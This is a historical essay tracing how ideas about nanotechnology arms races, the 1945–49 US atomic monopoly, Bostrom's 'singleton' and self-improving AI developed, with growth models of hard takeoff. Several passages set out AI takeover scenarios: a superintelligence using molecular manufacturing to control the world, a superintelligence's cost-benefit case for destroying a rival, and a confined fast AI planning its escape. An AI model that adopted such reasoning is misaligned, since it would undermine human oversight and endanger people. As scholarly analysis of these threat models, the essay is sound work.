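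Gubrud considered assemblers alongside "artificial general intelligence", in one of the earliest known uses of that phrase. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can do almost any industrial or military job that otherwise needs human intelligence. He argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war. With AI in their place, a military industry could run itself. Such an industry could by definition make more of itself, though probably far more slowly than assemblers could, so the same pressure to strike first might arise even if assemblers proved unworkable. He thought the worst case would be for both technologies to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive after the AI was ready.

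Some people in the American defence establishment took an interest. *Small Security* (2002), a National Defense University paper by Petersen and Egan, quoted Gubrud at length. It also quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had told an earlier Foresight conference that molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Jeremiah worried less about a great power than about "five smart guys from Somalia" or some other poor country. Kosal's *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014) reported that the suggestion of a new class of weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized".

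### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest historical test is the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not follow until August 1949. The gap of four years was about as long as Gubrud thought any assembler lead could be. The official figures for the American stockpile are in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

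| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

Between 1945 and 1949, the US atomic stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months on average. At that rate, a four-year lead should give a ratio of roughly 90 to 1. The United States had 170 bombs by the end of 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test. It had the kind of numerical advantage the formula predicts, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union.

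For most of those years, the Americans could not have delivered many bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bomb, all of them in one group based in New Mexico. These planes could not reach the Soviet Union without foreign bases. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the assembly teams combined could prepare only two per day. When General Curtis LeMay took over the Strategic Air Command late in 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew hit its target.

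The war plans assumed a much stronger force than the United States had. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student paper based largely on published histories, describes a 1947 plan called Broiler to drop 34 bombs on 24 cities. The planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the details of the stockpile from them until the end of 1947, and in June 1948 there were barely 50. Some targets were too far away for the crews to fly home. Many target folders were out of date, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

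More bombs would not necessarily have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In 1949, a military study known as the Harmon Report concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without much weakening the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen that will (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

The Soviet Union could not strike American cities with atomic bombs, but it had the larger army. It kept about 175 divisions, and by Avey's account the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster only ten, plus some brigades, against an attack in Europe. American intelligence thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or two by some estimates. In a war, the United States expected to retreat first, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then raise an army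 to return.

Some Americans still wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In December 1947, a board evaluating atomic tests in the Pacific reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman and told him the decision was political. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war soon afterwards and lost his post.

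Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that this quotation makes the policy of the 1940s look more settled than it was. War planners were thinking about how to win a war with a quick, devastating attack rather than how to deter one. But preventive war never became official policy, partly because of a strong belief that America should not strike first and partly because nobody could say what kind of threat would justify it.

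The American government also offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. A few days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up controls afterward. For the Soviet Union, the Baruch Plan meant opening the country to inspectors and ending its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs.

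The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", as it had more than enough causes. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, they distrusted each other, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement. In 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* concluded that truly effective atomic control would require the Soviet Union to open up so far that its system would begin to change, and that negotiation could not achieve this.

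The American nuclear monopoly made Stalin careful. Avey notes that he accepted American refusals over Italy and Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped a demand on Turkey. In June 1948, alarmed by plans for a West German state, he blocked the land routes to West Berlin, but he left the air corridors open and made no preparations for a wider war. When an airlift kept the city supplied, he lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. Avey found good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb, but little direct evidence that it shaped their decisions over Berlin. The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe or building his own bomb.

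The Americans also didn't know how much time they had. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* describes the intelligence effort as a failure in collection, analysis and distribution. A leader in that position doesn't know L, so it can't calculate its lead from any formula. It might wait too long, or attack in a panic when it still has years.

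Someone who accepts Drexler's scenario can reasonably argue that assemblers would have solved many of the problems of 1947 by making bombers, spare parts, runways and perhaps swarms of reconnaissance devices within weeks. Two obstacles would have remained: the Soviet threat to Europe, if the leading country could not disarm the Red Army quickly enough, and American leaders' unwillingness to start a war. American leaders remained unwilling even after the shortages ended. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights, but the United States did not attack.

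But this is only one case, and as Zaidi and Dafoe note, a single large shock could have changed the outcome. Truman led a war-weary democracy, and a government with fewer scruples might have chosen differently, especially if it expected a quick and easy victory.

Gubrud drew a lesson from the years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides had atomic weapons but neither felt safe from a surprise attack. He points out that American forces spent the 1950s ready to launch a massive first strike if war seemed certain, and that the crisis came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war. Neither side gave in to the pressure to strike first, but they had days to think during the Cuban crisis. In that time, a stock of assemblers that copied themselves every fifteen minutes could grow as large as its energy and material allowed.

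## From a temporary lead to a permanent world order

Drexler thought the leading force would probably use its temporary advantage to stop its opponents from building assemblers, unless it felt sure of winning an arms race. But rivals could try again ten or fifty years later, so the leading force would have to stop them every time.

The Extropians argued about this step on their email list for two weeks in the late summer of 1997. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, was at the centre of the argument. About a year later he was using the word "singleton" for the outcome he expected.

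### The first nanopower

The thread was called "Goo prophylaxis" (protection against gray goo), but its members soon began discussing deliberate attacks. Bostrom had suggested that people might all live in a virtual reality where they could do no major harm, while "a single entity" ruled the physical world. On 24 August, Yudkowsky replied that he had considered and rejected this idea, because nobody would help a group that announced such a plan. He did expect one entity or a small group to control nanotechnology. Giving it to everyone, he wrote, would be like handing every human the launch buttons for all the world's nuclear weapons.

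Another member, Hal Finney, instead predicted a patchwork of large stable regions held by cooperating replicators, with "war zones" between them. On 26 August, Bostrom wrote that his intuitions were exactly the opposite. Finney seemed to assume that "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion", which Bostrom found very dubious. He also doubted that such a patchwork would be stable, but could not yet say why.

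Mark Grant answered within hours, with messages from imaginary Extropians in parallel universes. One, writing in 1937, expects the first nuclear power to rule the world, and another, writing in 1337, expects the same of the first power with gunpowder. Grant argued that a balance of power soon forms if several groups can develop a new technology. But he allowed that the present might differ because one group could already be strong enough to prevent competing research.

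The next day, Bostrom called that exception "one of the main reasons" for his view, and added that a stronger nanopower could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair its own war damage. He said he was predicting this outcome, not recommending it.

Yudkowsky also answered Grant a day later. He wrote that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could "utterly subdue the enemy within days". Nuclear weapons could have done it, he added, "but we didn't". He thought three or four nanopowers might be about as stable as the nuclear powers of 1997, depending on the chances of a successful first strike, but that everyone would be doomed if there were more than a hundred.

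Yudkowsky's nuclear example is weak because the United States of the late 1940s had too few bombs, and too few ways to deliver them, to subdue the Soviet Union within days. Grant wrote in September that the Americans would still have needed an infantry invasion. He added that some of the Manhattan Project's scientists had passed its secrets to the Soviet Union because they saw the danger of a world with only one nuclear power. A nanotechnology project could leak in the same way.

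### Feynman's ladder

In *Goo prophylaxis*, the engineer Carl Feynman (1997) doubted that the first nanopower would ever get far enough ahead. He agreed that an army facing diamond-like machines would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship, but he did not believe that engineers would leap straight from present-day materials to diamond. A stiffer assembler can work more precisely and form tighter bonds, which make stiffer material. So it takes a fairly stiff assembler to make a stiffer one.

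He therefore expected progress in four steps, with each material used to build the next. Protein, which is about as strong and stiff as nylon, would build something like Kevlar, followed by something like quartz, something like sapphire, and finally diamond. Each step would take thousands of person-years of work by good scientists and engineers. He thought nobody could complete all four steps alone and in secret, and that by the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience in fighting with the earlier kinds.

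Bostrom asked why the steps should take so long, given that Drexler already had some nice designs and engineers mainly lacked the tools to build them. Feynman replied that he estimated the simplest self-reproducing bacterium contains about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. The first program of that size that he knew of, IBM's OS/360, had taken 5,000 man-years. Drexler and Merkle had worked for years and produced some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts. At that rate, he wrote, a complete assembler would take about a thousand years.

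Bostrom pointed out that people had designed a working computer inside Conway's Life, a simple mathematical world of cells on a grid, by combining identical parts into larger identical parts. Feynman answered that Life is a perfect world in which engineering reduces to mathematics, while real machines meet stray molecules and break down. If a replicator fails, on average, before it finishes a copy, its numbers can't grow. He thought a replicator that works only in a sterile tank of pure feedstock would be easier to design but far less useful in a war.

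Feynman has so far been closer to the truth about the speed of nanotechnology, since there is still no general-purpose assembler 29 years later. But he made a large exception for superintelligence. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence might come first and do a thousand years of expert work in a short time. Only the lack of molecular tools would then hold it back, and it would climb Feynman's ladder almost instantly. "I entirely agree", Feynman wrote. His ladder is therefore an argument only against a sudden breakthrough by human engineers, and doesn't rule out one by a superintelligence.

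### Keeping the lead

Feynman also argued that a leader could not keep its discoveries to itself. Each generation of machines would need huge resources, which the leader would have to get by selling products or threatening people. Either would attract attention, and then everyone else would "work like crazy to catch up". Bostrom replied that "the leading power will work like crazy to keep the lead". If everyone works equally hard, the one who starts ahead should arrive first. Another member, Damien Sullivan, suggested that the trailing laboratories could catch up by working together, though he did not say that they would pull ahead. Bostrom answered that the leading laboratory could find partners too, and would be more attractive to join.

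But the laboratories do not all have the same work to do. Feynman pointed out that a pioneer runs down many blind alleys, while its followers know roughly what works. The Soviet Union had caught up quickly on the atomic bomb, despite a devastated economy, because it knew where to put its efforts. (It also had spies.)

Copying can shorten a lead without ending it. Suppose the leader takes three years for each of Feynman's four steps, while a rival needs only two years to copy a step but starts four years late. By the second step the rival is two years behind, and it stays two years behind because it can't copy a machine that the leader has not yet built. The leader reaches diamond in year 12 and the rival in year 14. To catch up, the rival has to make its own discoveries.

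Whether a two-year lead matters depends on how much military power each step adds. Bostrom thought this could vary dramatically, and wrote that even if development were long and slow, there would be some point where "a slight progression yielded huge military payoff". He did not say which step that would be. This is a better argument than his remark about hard work, because if it is right, a power could win with a short lead even when progress is slow. Bostrom later added that as design work speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in technology.

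Even if the rivals kept pace, Bostrom did not expect them to coexist for long. He borrowed Drexler's image of two men pointing guns at each other's heads, who are evenly matched but not in a stable situation. Gubrud had worried about much the same thing.

### Whether an attack would pay

A leader that can destroy its rivals still needs a reason to do it. Feynman thought conquest would cost more than it was worth. Nanotechnology makes conquest cheaper, but it makes everything else cheaper too, so there is less to gain. A state that wants natural resources can get them from the asteroid belt. Feynman later added that trade might pay better than conquest because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

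On 31 August, Bostrom answered with a cost-benefit analysis. He imagined a superintelligence facing a weaker one that refuses to merge with it. An attack would tie up some resources, cause some damage and destroy a trading partner. In return, the winner would get the half of the reachable universe that its rival would otherwise have had, and safety from any later attack. It could use the captured resources to make whatever it would have bought from its rival.

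Comparative advantage does not refute this, because it shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that trade is better than taking everything the other side owns. Eric Watt Forste made the stronger economic objection that a conqueror gets its enemies' land but loses the use of their minds, which matter more in an information economy. That is a serious loss for a human government, but perhaps not for a superintelligence that could create as many new minds as it wanted.

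Bostrom's analysis also takes for granted that the attack succeeds. Peter McCluskey objected that an attacker can't know what defences its opponents have hidden or might invent. If the first strike fails, it leaves behind powerful enemies with a new reason to destroy the attacker. A simple formula can include this risk. Suppose that a failed attack costs the attacker everything. Let *p* be the probability of success, *v* the value of sharing the universe as a fraction of the value of owning it all, and *r* the probability that the rival will otherwise destroy the attacker later. Leaving ethics aside, attacking pays only if

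p > v(1 − r)

If half a universe is worth half as much as a whole one, *v* is 0.5, and the attack is worthwhile at anything better than even odds. But a government might be almost as happy with half a universe as with a whole one. If *v* is 0.99 and the government completely trusts its rival, it should attack only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. If it sees a 30% risk that the rival will later destroy it, the threshold drops to about 69%, so even a leader with no interest in conquest might attack out of fear.

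Finney expected that most of the people who might first control nanotechnology would refuse to kill innocent people just because they might become competitors, whatever the calculation showed. The American atomic monopoly gives him some support. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study from the US Defense Department's archives, names Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason their government did not exploit the monopoly. Bostrom noted that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had both favoured a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, but he conceded that no strike took place and that perhaps none would the next time either.

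The thread ended in disagreement. On 3 September, Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, listed four points on which he thought members had nearly reached consensus. The last was that, ethics aside, a nanopower able to eliminate its competition or keep it from arising would gain more than it lost by doing so. Feynman disagreed "utterly", Forste called the point "flat-out false", and Sullivan answered the suggestion of a near consensus with "Nope." In his revised list, Bostrom joked that he had been looking for a consensus of the wise, defined as those who mostly agreed with him.

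### From nanopower to singleton

During the thread, Bostrom said he was planning a paper on nanotechnology and strategy that would use material from it. By September 1998, he had a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on singletons on his website, which may have been the same project. In a post to the list that month, he defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is limited only by physical nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form "in the non-distant future".

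Bostrom was still writing about nanotechnology. On the same day, Bostrom (1998) argued in *Singularity* that uploads (human minds running on computers) could direct a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds. Given enough raw materials, they could build themselves larger and faster computers, and machines to collect more materials, in less than 24 hours.

The other members wanted to know what exactly would be single about a singleton. Yudkowsky was not sure there was a valid distinction between "many" and "one". In November, Bostrom admitted he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds and have any of a large number of goals. It would avoid global waste, such as the race to colonize space that Robin Hanson had described in a paper. McCluskey suggested the name "noncoercive world government", and thought the phrase sounded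 odd because such a government would be so hard to achieve. Bostrom replied that a singleton could give uploads a world where it was physically impossible to injure or rob each other.

Bostrom had sketched a world like that in the 1997 thread. Everyone would live as an upload with almost complete freedom, and a robot outside would do only what the majority had agreed on. When somebody asked whether people who refused to be uploaded would be forced, he replied "Yes".

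*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short paper published in a philosophy journal in 2006, gave the concept its lasting form. Under its definition, the agency at the head of the world order can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The 1998 definition mentioned only external competition. Under the new one, a conqueror that has beaten every foreign enemy but could still fall to a coup is not yet a singleton.

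A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify as a singleton if it were so powerful that nobody could thwart it. Such a machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. In one, all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. In another, a moral code requires its followers to favour one another and spreads until everyone else would benefit from joining. The result would be a singleton if the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world.

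All of these can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom hoped that a good singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful rush into space, and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. It could also stop one state or small group from using superintelligence or nanotechnology to seize enormous resources. The great danger is that a singleton might turn out badly. People can leave a badly run state, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and better-run countries show its citizens what they are missing, but none of this would help against a bad singleton. Creating one by force could also be costly and dangerous in a world with several strong powers.

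Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This is a weaker claim than his 1998 thesis that a singleton would form soon. It is also hard to assess because the definition of a singleton is so broad. Someone who expects a peaceful world federation in a thousand years could agree with him and still think that no laboratory will ever conquer the world.

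Bostrom's historical evidence is the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. But some recent history points the other way. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make a singleton less likely.

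The paper lists several ways a singleton could arise, including growing public support and a catastrophe that shows the need for one. It also says that a single agency might get a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. Drexler had said the same about the leading force, and Bostrom cites *Engines of Creation* in a footnote to the sentence about the lead, so he knew he was restating an argument from the assembler literature. He examined such leads at length nine years later in *Superintelligence*.

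Another footnote cites Gubrud on the danger of nanotechnology arms races. Gubrud had doubted that a single state would win such a race, and feared what several well-armed states might do to each other. Bostrom saw that danger as a reason to want a singleton.

The idea also has origins unrelated to assemblers. In a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) links *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones, to the expectation that an arms race in machine intelligence would end in a singleton. In the novel, an American and a Soviet defence computer join forces and take control of the world.

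### What it would take to last

A leading force could keep others from building assemblers without controlling their taxes or borders, so the last step of the assembler scenario seems to require much less than a singleton. Staying ahead permanently would require more, because a rival might overtake the leader with another technology, such as AI. The leader would have to monitor every field that could threaten it, and the more it monitored and prohibited, the closer it would come to governing the world.

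Bostrom wrote that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies were good enough to stop challenges from within. This condition is demanding because small risks add up. If the chance of a successful revolt or escape is 1% per year, the singleton has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance is about 82%.

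Some of that risk would come from the singleton's own members. Yudkowsky asked in 1997 who would guard the guardians, and thought nanotechnology might provide a perfect lie detector. Bostrom's paper also mentions reliable lie detection as something that could help a singleton form. But rulers could use such a device on everyone else and refuse to be tested themselves.

Finney thought that the way a power came to rule might make it fragile. After destroying all its competitors, it would keep looking for enemies, and might find them among its own parts that seemed too independent. It would also want to expand quickly across the stars while keeping everyone loyal to a single purpose. He suspected it would end up with a rigid, simplified way of thinking that it could copy reliably. Finney admitted this was "a pretty fuzzy argument".

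Bostrom answered that the dominant power could include everyone willing to cooperate, which he hoped would be most of the world. The coalition would disarm the remaining states but not exterminate their people. If the coalition later wanted more diversity, it could create it deliberately. A broad coalition would cause less resentment than a conquest, but its members would know how to build assemblers, and some might one day want to leave.

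Distance makes the problem harder. By Bostrom's definition, a government that rules the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. An order sent to the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, so distant colonies would have to remain loyal without supervision. Human governments would find that loyalty very hard to maintain, since their leaders die and their colonies have often broken away. Software can at least make exact copies of itself and check them for changes, so a permanent singleton is easier to imagine under a machine than under the human leading force Drexler had in mind.

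## From self-copying machines to self-improving AI

The idea of a machine that surpasses its makers is older than the assembler. Drexler was still a small child when Good (1959) wrote, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes.

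### Good and Vinge

Good expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. This might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

The famous version is Good's later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and that human survival depended on building one early.

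Good's argument supports the claim that the machine could design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving, no later machine will be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink too fast, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee.

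In this argument, Good compared machines with people. He did not describe one project gaining a lead over another, or what its owners might do with that lead, so the argument has nothing like Drexler's leading force.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the idea popular in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology.

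Vinge argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds in still less time. He compared this to the evolution of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that runs such simulations much faster than people do might gain a similar advantage over them. Vinge thought the change might take a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

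Vinge credited Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". He discussed Drexler for other reasons, praising his insight into how far technology might go but rejecting his proposal to control superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement. A confined machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards has a year to plan for every half-minute that passes outside.

### Drexler's own explosion

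Drexler had also written about self-improving AI by then. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he stated that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability". The book therefore described both runaway self-replication and runaway self-improvement.

Drexler may well have picked up the second idea from AI researchers. His advisor, Marvin Minsky, had written in 1966, twenty years before *Engines of Creation*, that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programs have a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Some ideas may have passed from AI to nanotechnology before any passed the other way.

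*Engines of Creation* also discusses EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built a few years earlier. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and the program discarded them. Yudkowsky later called EURISKO the first truly self-enhancing AI, but noted that it could not program abilities for new kinds of problems. EURISKO improved for a while and then stalled, as Good's machines would if their gains kept halving.

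### Yudkowsky's three years to infinity

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky wrote *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, telling them that something much more powerful was on the way. He argued that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that once computers do the research, they will double every eighteen *subjective* months, so each doubling will halve the time until the next. The intervals of 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on add up to 36 months, so he concluded that "computing power goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers.

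He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and that the computers of the day performed 10¹². Closing that gap takes 16 to 17 doublings, or about 25 years. Adding the last three years gave him a date of about 2025.

In the same email, he called the argument "totally implausible" as it stood. He considered it too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. The first point is the standard objection to Drexler's doubling assemblers, which would run out of resources just as bacteria run out of food. Yudkowsky thought intelligence could find ways around such limits.

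His web page *Staring into the Singularity* has a longer version, in which the first doubling takes two years and the whole process takes four. When Hanson criticized it in 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a realistic scenario. The illustration left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, slightly ahead of schedule, but the predicted jump to infinite computing power three years later did not happen. The calculation assumed that a computer with as much raw power as a brain could do research, but it would still have needed software capable of doing so.

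### What nanotechnology was for

Nanotechnology had several roles in Yudkowsky's early writing. In the 1996 email, he treated it as a competing technology that would come too late, because he expected merely human intelligence to be long gone before nanotechnology became familiar.

A year later, nanotechnology had become the way for an AI to act on the world. Another Extropian had imagined a superhuman intelligence emerging from the World Wide Web and completing the singularity in about two weeks. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Yudkowsky replied that it could take much less time if any protein synthesis machines were connected to the Web, or any scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can move single atoms. The AI would use this ordinary laboratory equipment to make its first molecular tools, following Drexler's path from proteins to machines but doing the engineers'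 work itself.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to describe the runaway more exactly. He considered a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code, and distinguished between its intelligence, efficiency and power, meaning the computing hardware available to it. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. He used the term "Transcend Point" for the stage at which each gain leads to another at least as large.

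A little arithmetic shows why that threshold matters. If each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain *m* times as large, the total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as *m* is less than 1. At 0.5, the program ends up with twice the original gain, and at 0.99 with a hundred times as much. At 1 or above, there is no limit. The formula for a factory that makes a share C of its own parts is the same, with C in place of *m*. A seed AI below the threshold is like a lunar factory that still needs parts from Earth. It depends on its programmers for new ideas.

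In the short run, the hardware would stay fixed, even if the AI had taken over the whole internet. The hardware would grow quickly only once the AI was intelligent enough to design better circuits, help with molecular manufacturing or solve protein folding. From then on, each gain in intelligence would bring more hardware as well as better code. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology "rapid infrastructure" and expected the first sharp rise in intelligence to be large enough for the AI to achieve it.

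Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, doubted that a machine of human ability would soon become drastically superintelligent. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection he had received, and repeatedly conceded that More could be right. Nearly all humans have about the same intelligence, so any mind might face an obstacle at that level. Yudkowsky answered that humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but a program that understood its own design could rewrite itself. He guessed that even if an AI got stuck near the human level, it would break through within ten years.

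By then he had less faith in a breakthrough made by people with assemblers. In one scenario he listed, a group gets advanced nanotechnology, which he called "drextech", so far ahead of everyone else that it controls the material world. He rated this only "very slightly plausible" because he didn't think programming the machines would be easy enough. A year earlier, he had expected one entity or a small group to control nanotechnology. His doubt about human programmers did not apply to a superintelligence, so he could reject a human leading force but still accept a machine in that role.

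### Hard takeoff in 2001

Vinge was using the phrases "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" by September 1998, in a debate Robin Hanson organized. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited, including Good, Drexler, Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thirteen of them sent comments, but Good and Drexler did not. The argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list.

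In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed founding an institution to bring about the singularity, and the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Its first major publication on safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), defined hard takeoff as a mind going from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours".

The definition covers only the mind, so a program sealed in a laboratory could go through a hard takeoff without changing anything outside. Yudkowsky again used nanotechnology to connect a hard takeoff to power over the world. In his Sysop Scenario, a friendly AI goes through a hard takeoff and develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route. It then becomes a kind of operating system for the solar system and sends tiny machines across the Earth. Everyone alive can choose between staying on Earth and becoming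 an upload with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

This is a singleton, though Yudkowsky used a different word. He expected one because he thought the alternative would not last. If new superintelligences keep appearing, most may be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and consume everyone who lacks a perfect defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

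He also argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a safe AI could help people handle nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. Nanotechnology might even make AI more dangerous, since the extra computing power would make it easier to build an AI, and one that takes off faster, but not obviously easier to build a friendly one. In a footnote, he wrote that a roughly human-level AI with a nanocomputer would be a superintelligence.

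Drexler endorsed Yudkowsky's book, writing that it had started to close one of the biggest gaps in people's view of the future. Yudkowsky later said that everything he had written up to 2002 was obsolete, so these texts are better evidence of where the argument came from than of what he now believes.

### Each technology as a route to the other

Bostrom, in London, had similar ideas. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he suggested that superhuman AI would quickly lead to advanced nanotechnology, if such technology is possible, and vice versa. An AI could work out how to build the first molecular machines, and molecular machines could build working replicas of the best human brains, running several orders of magnitude faster. He cited Drexler on the technology and its consequences.

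Bostrom admitted in a note that the second half was oversimplified. To a brain sped up a million times, the outside world would seem a million times slower, which might be unbearable and would make sensory input hard to interpret. Building a replica also requires a detailed scan of the original brain and enough neuroscience to know which details matter.

In Hanson's debate the following year, he no longer treated the two technologies as equals, but saw superintelligence as more important and nanotechnology as the faster way to use it. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still face huge design problems and would take several years to make most things in the new way. He thought superintelligence might still bring a singularity without nanotechnology, even if nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer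 within days.

The record supports only a limited claim about Drexler's influence. The idea of machines that design better machines came from Good and other early computer scientists, and it did not depend on assemblers. Drexler supplied an account of how a superintelligence could act on the physical world in days instead of decades. Yudkowsky openly relied on him for this. In 1998 he told the Extropians that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and trusted Drexler that fast infrastructure was possible. Drexler also described a leader that uses its advantage to stop its rivals, and Bostrom cited him for that.

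Later writers gave nanotechnology a smaller role. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions it with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress might bring.

### Copying compared with improving

A self-copying assembler produces more machines of the same design, and the billionth copy works no faster than the first. The population N grows in proportion to its size:

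dN/dt = kN

Every doubling takes the same time, which is about 0.69/k.

Self-improvement is different because better machines also get better at improving themselves. Let I stand for an AI's ability to do AI research. A simple model is

dI/dt = kIᵃ

where the exponent *a* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. At *a* = 1, the equation is the same as for assemblers. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2¹⁻ᵃ. Below 1, each takes longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

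| *a* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | When I becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | 2 years | after 2 years |

Mathematicians call a point where a function becomes infinite a singularity. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a 2001 message, Yudkowsky said that people first used the word in this sense in this context. In his 1996 calculation, *a* = 2 because each doubling takes half as long as the last. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying at some point, as it does for assemblers.

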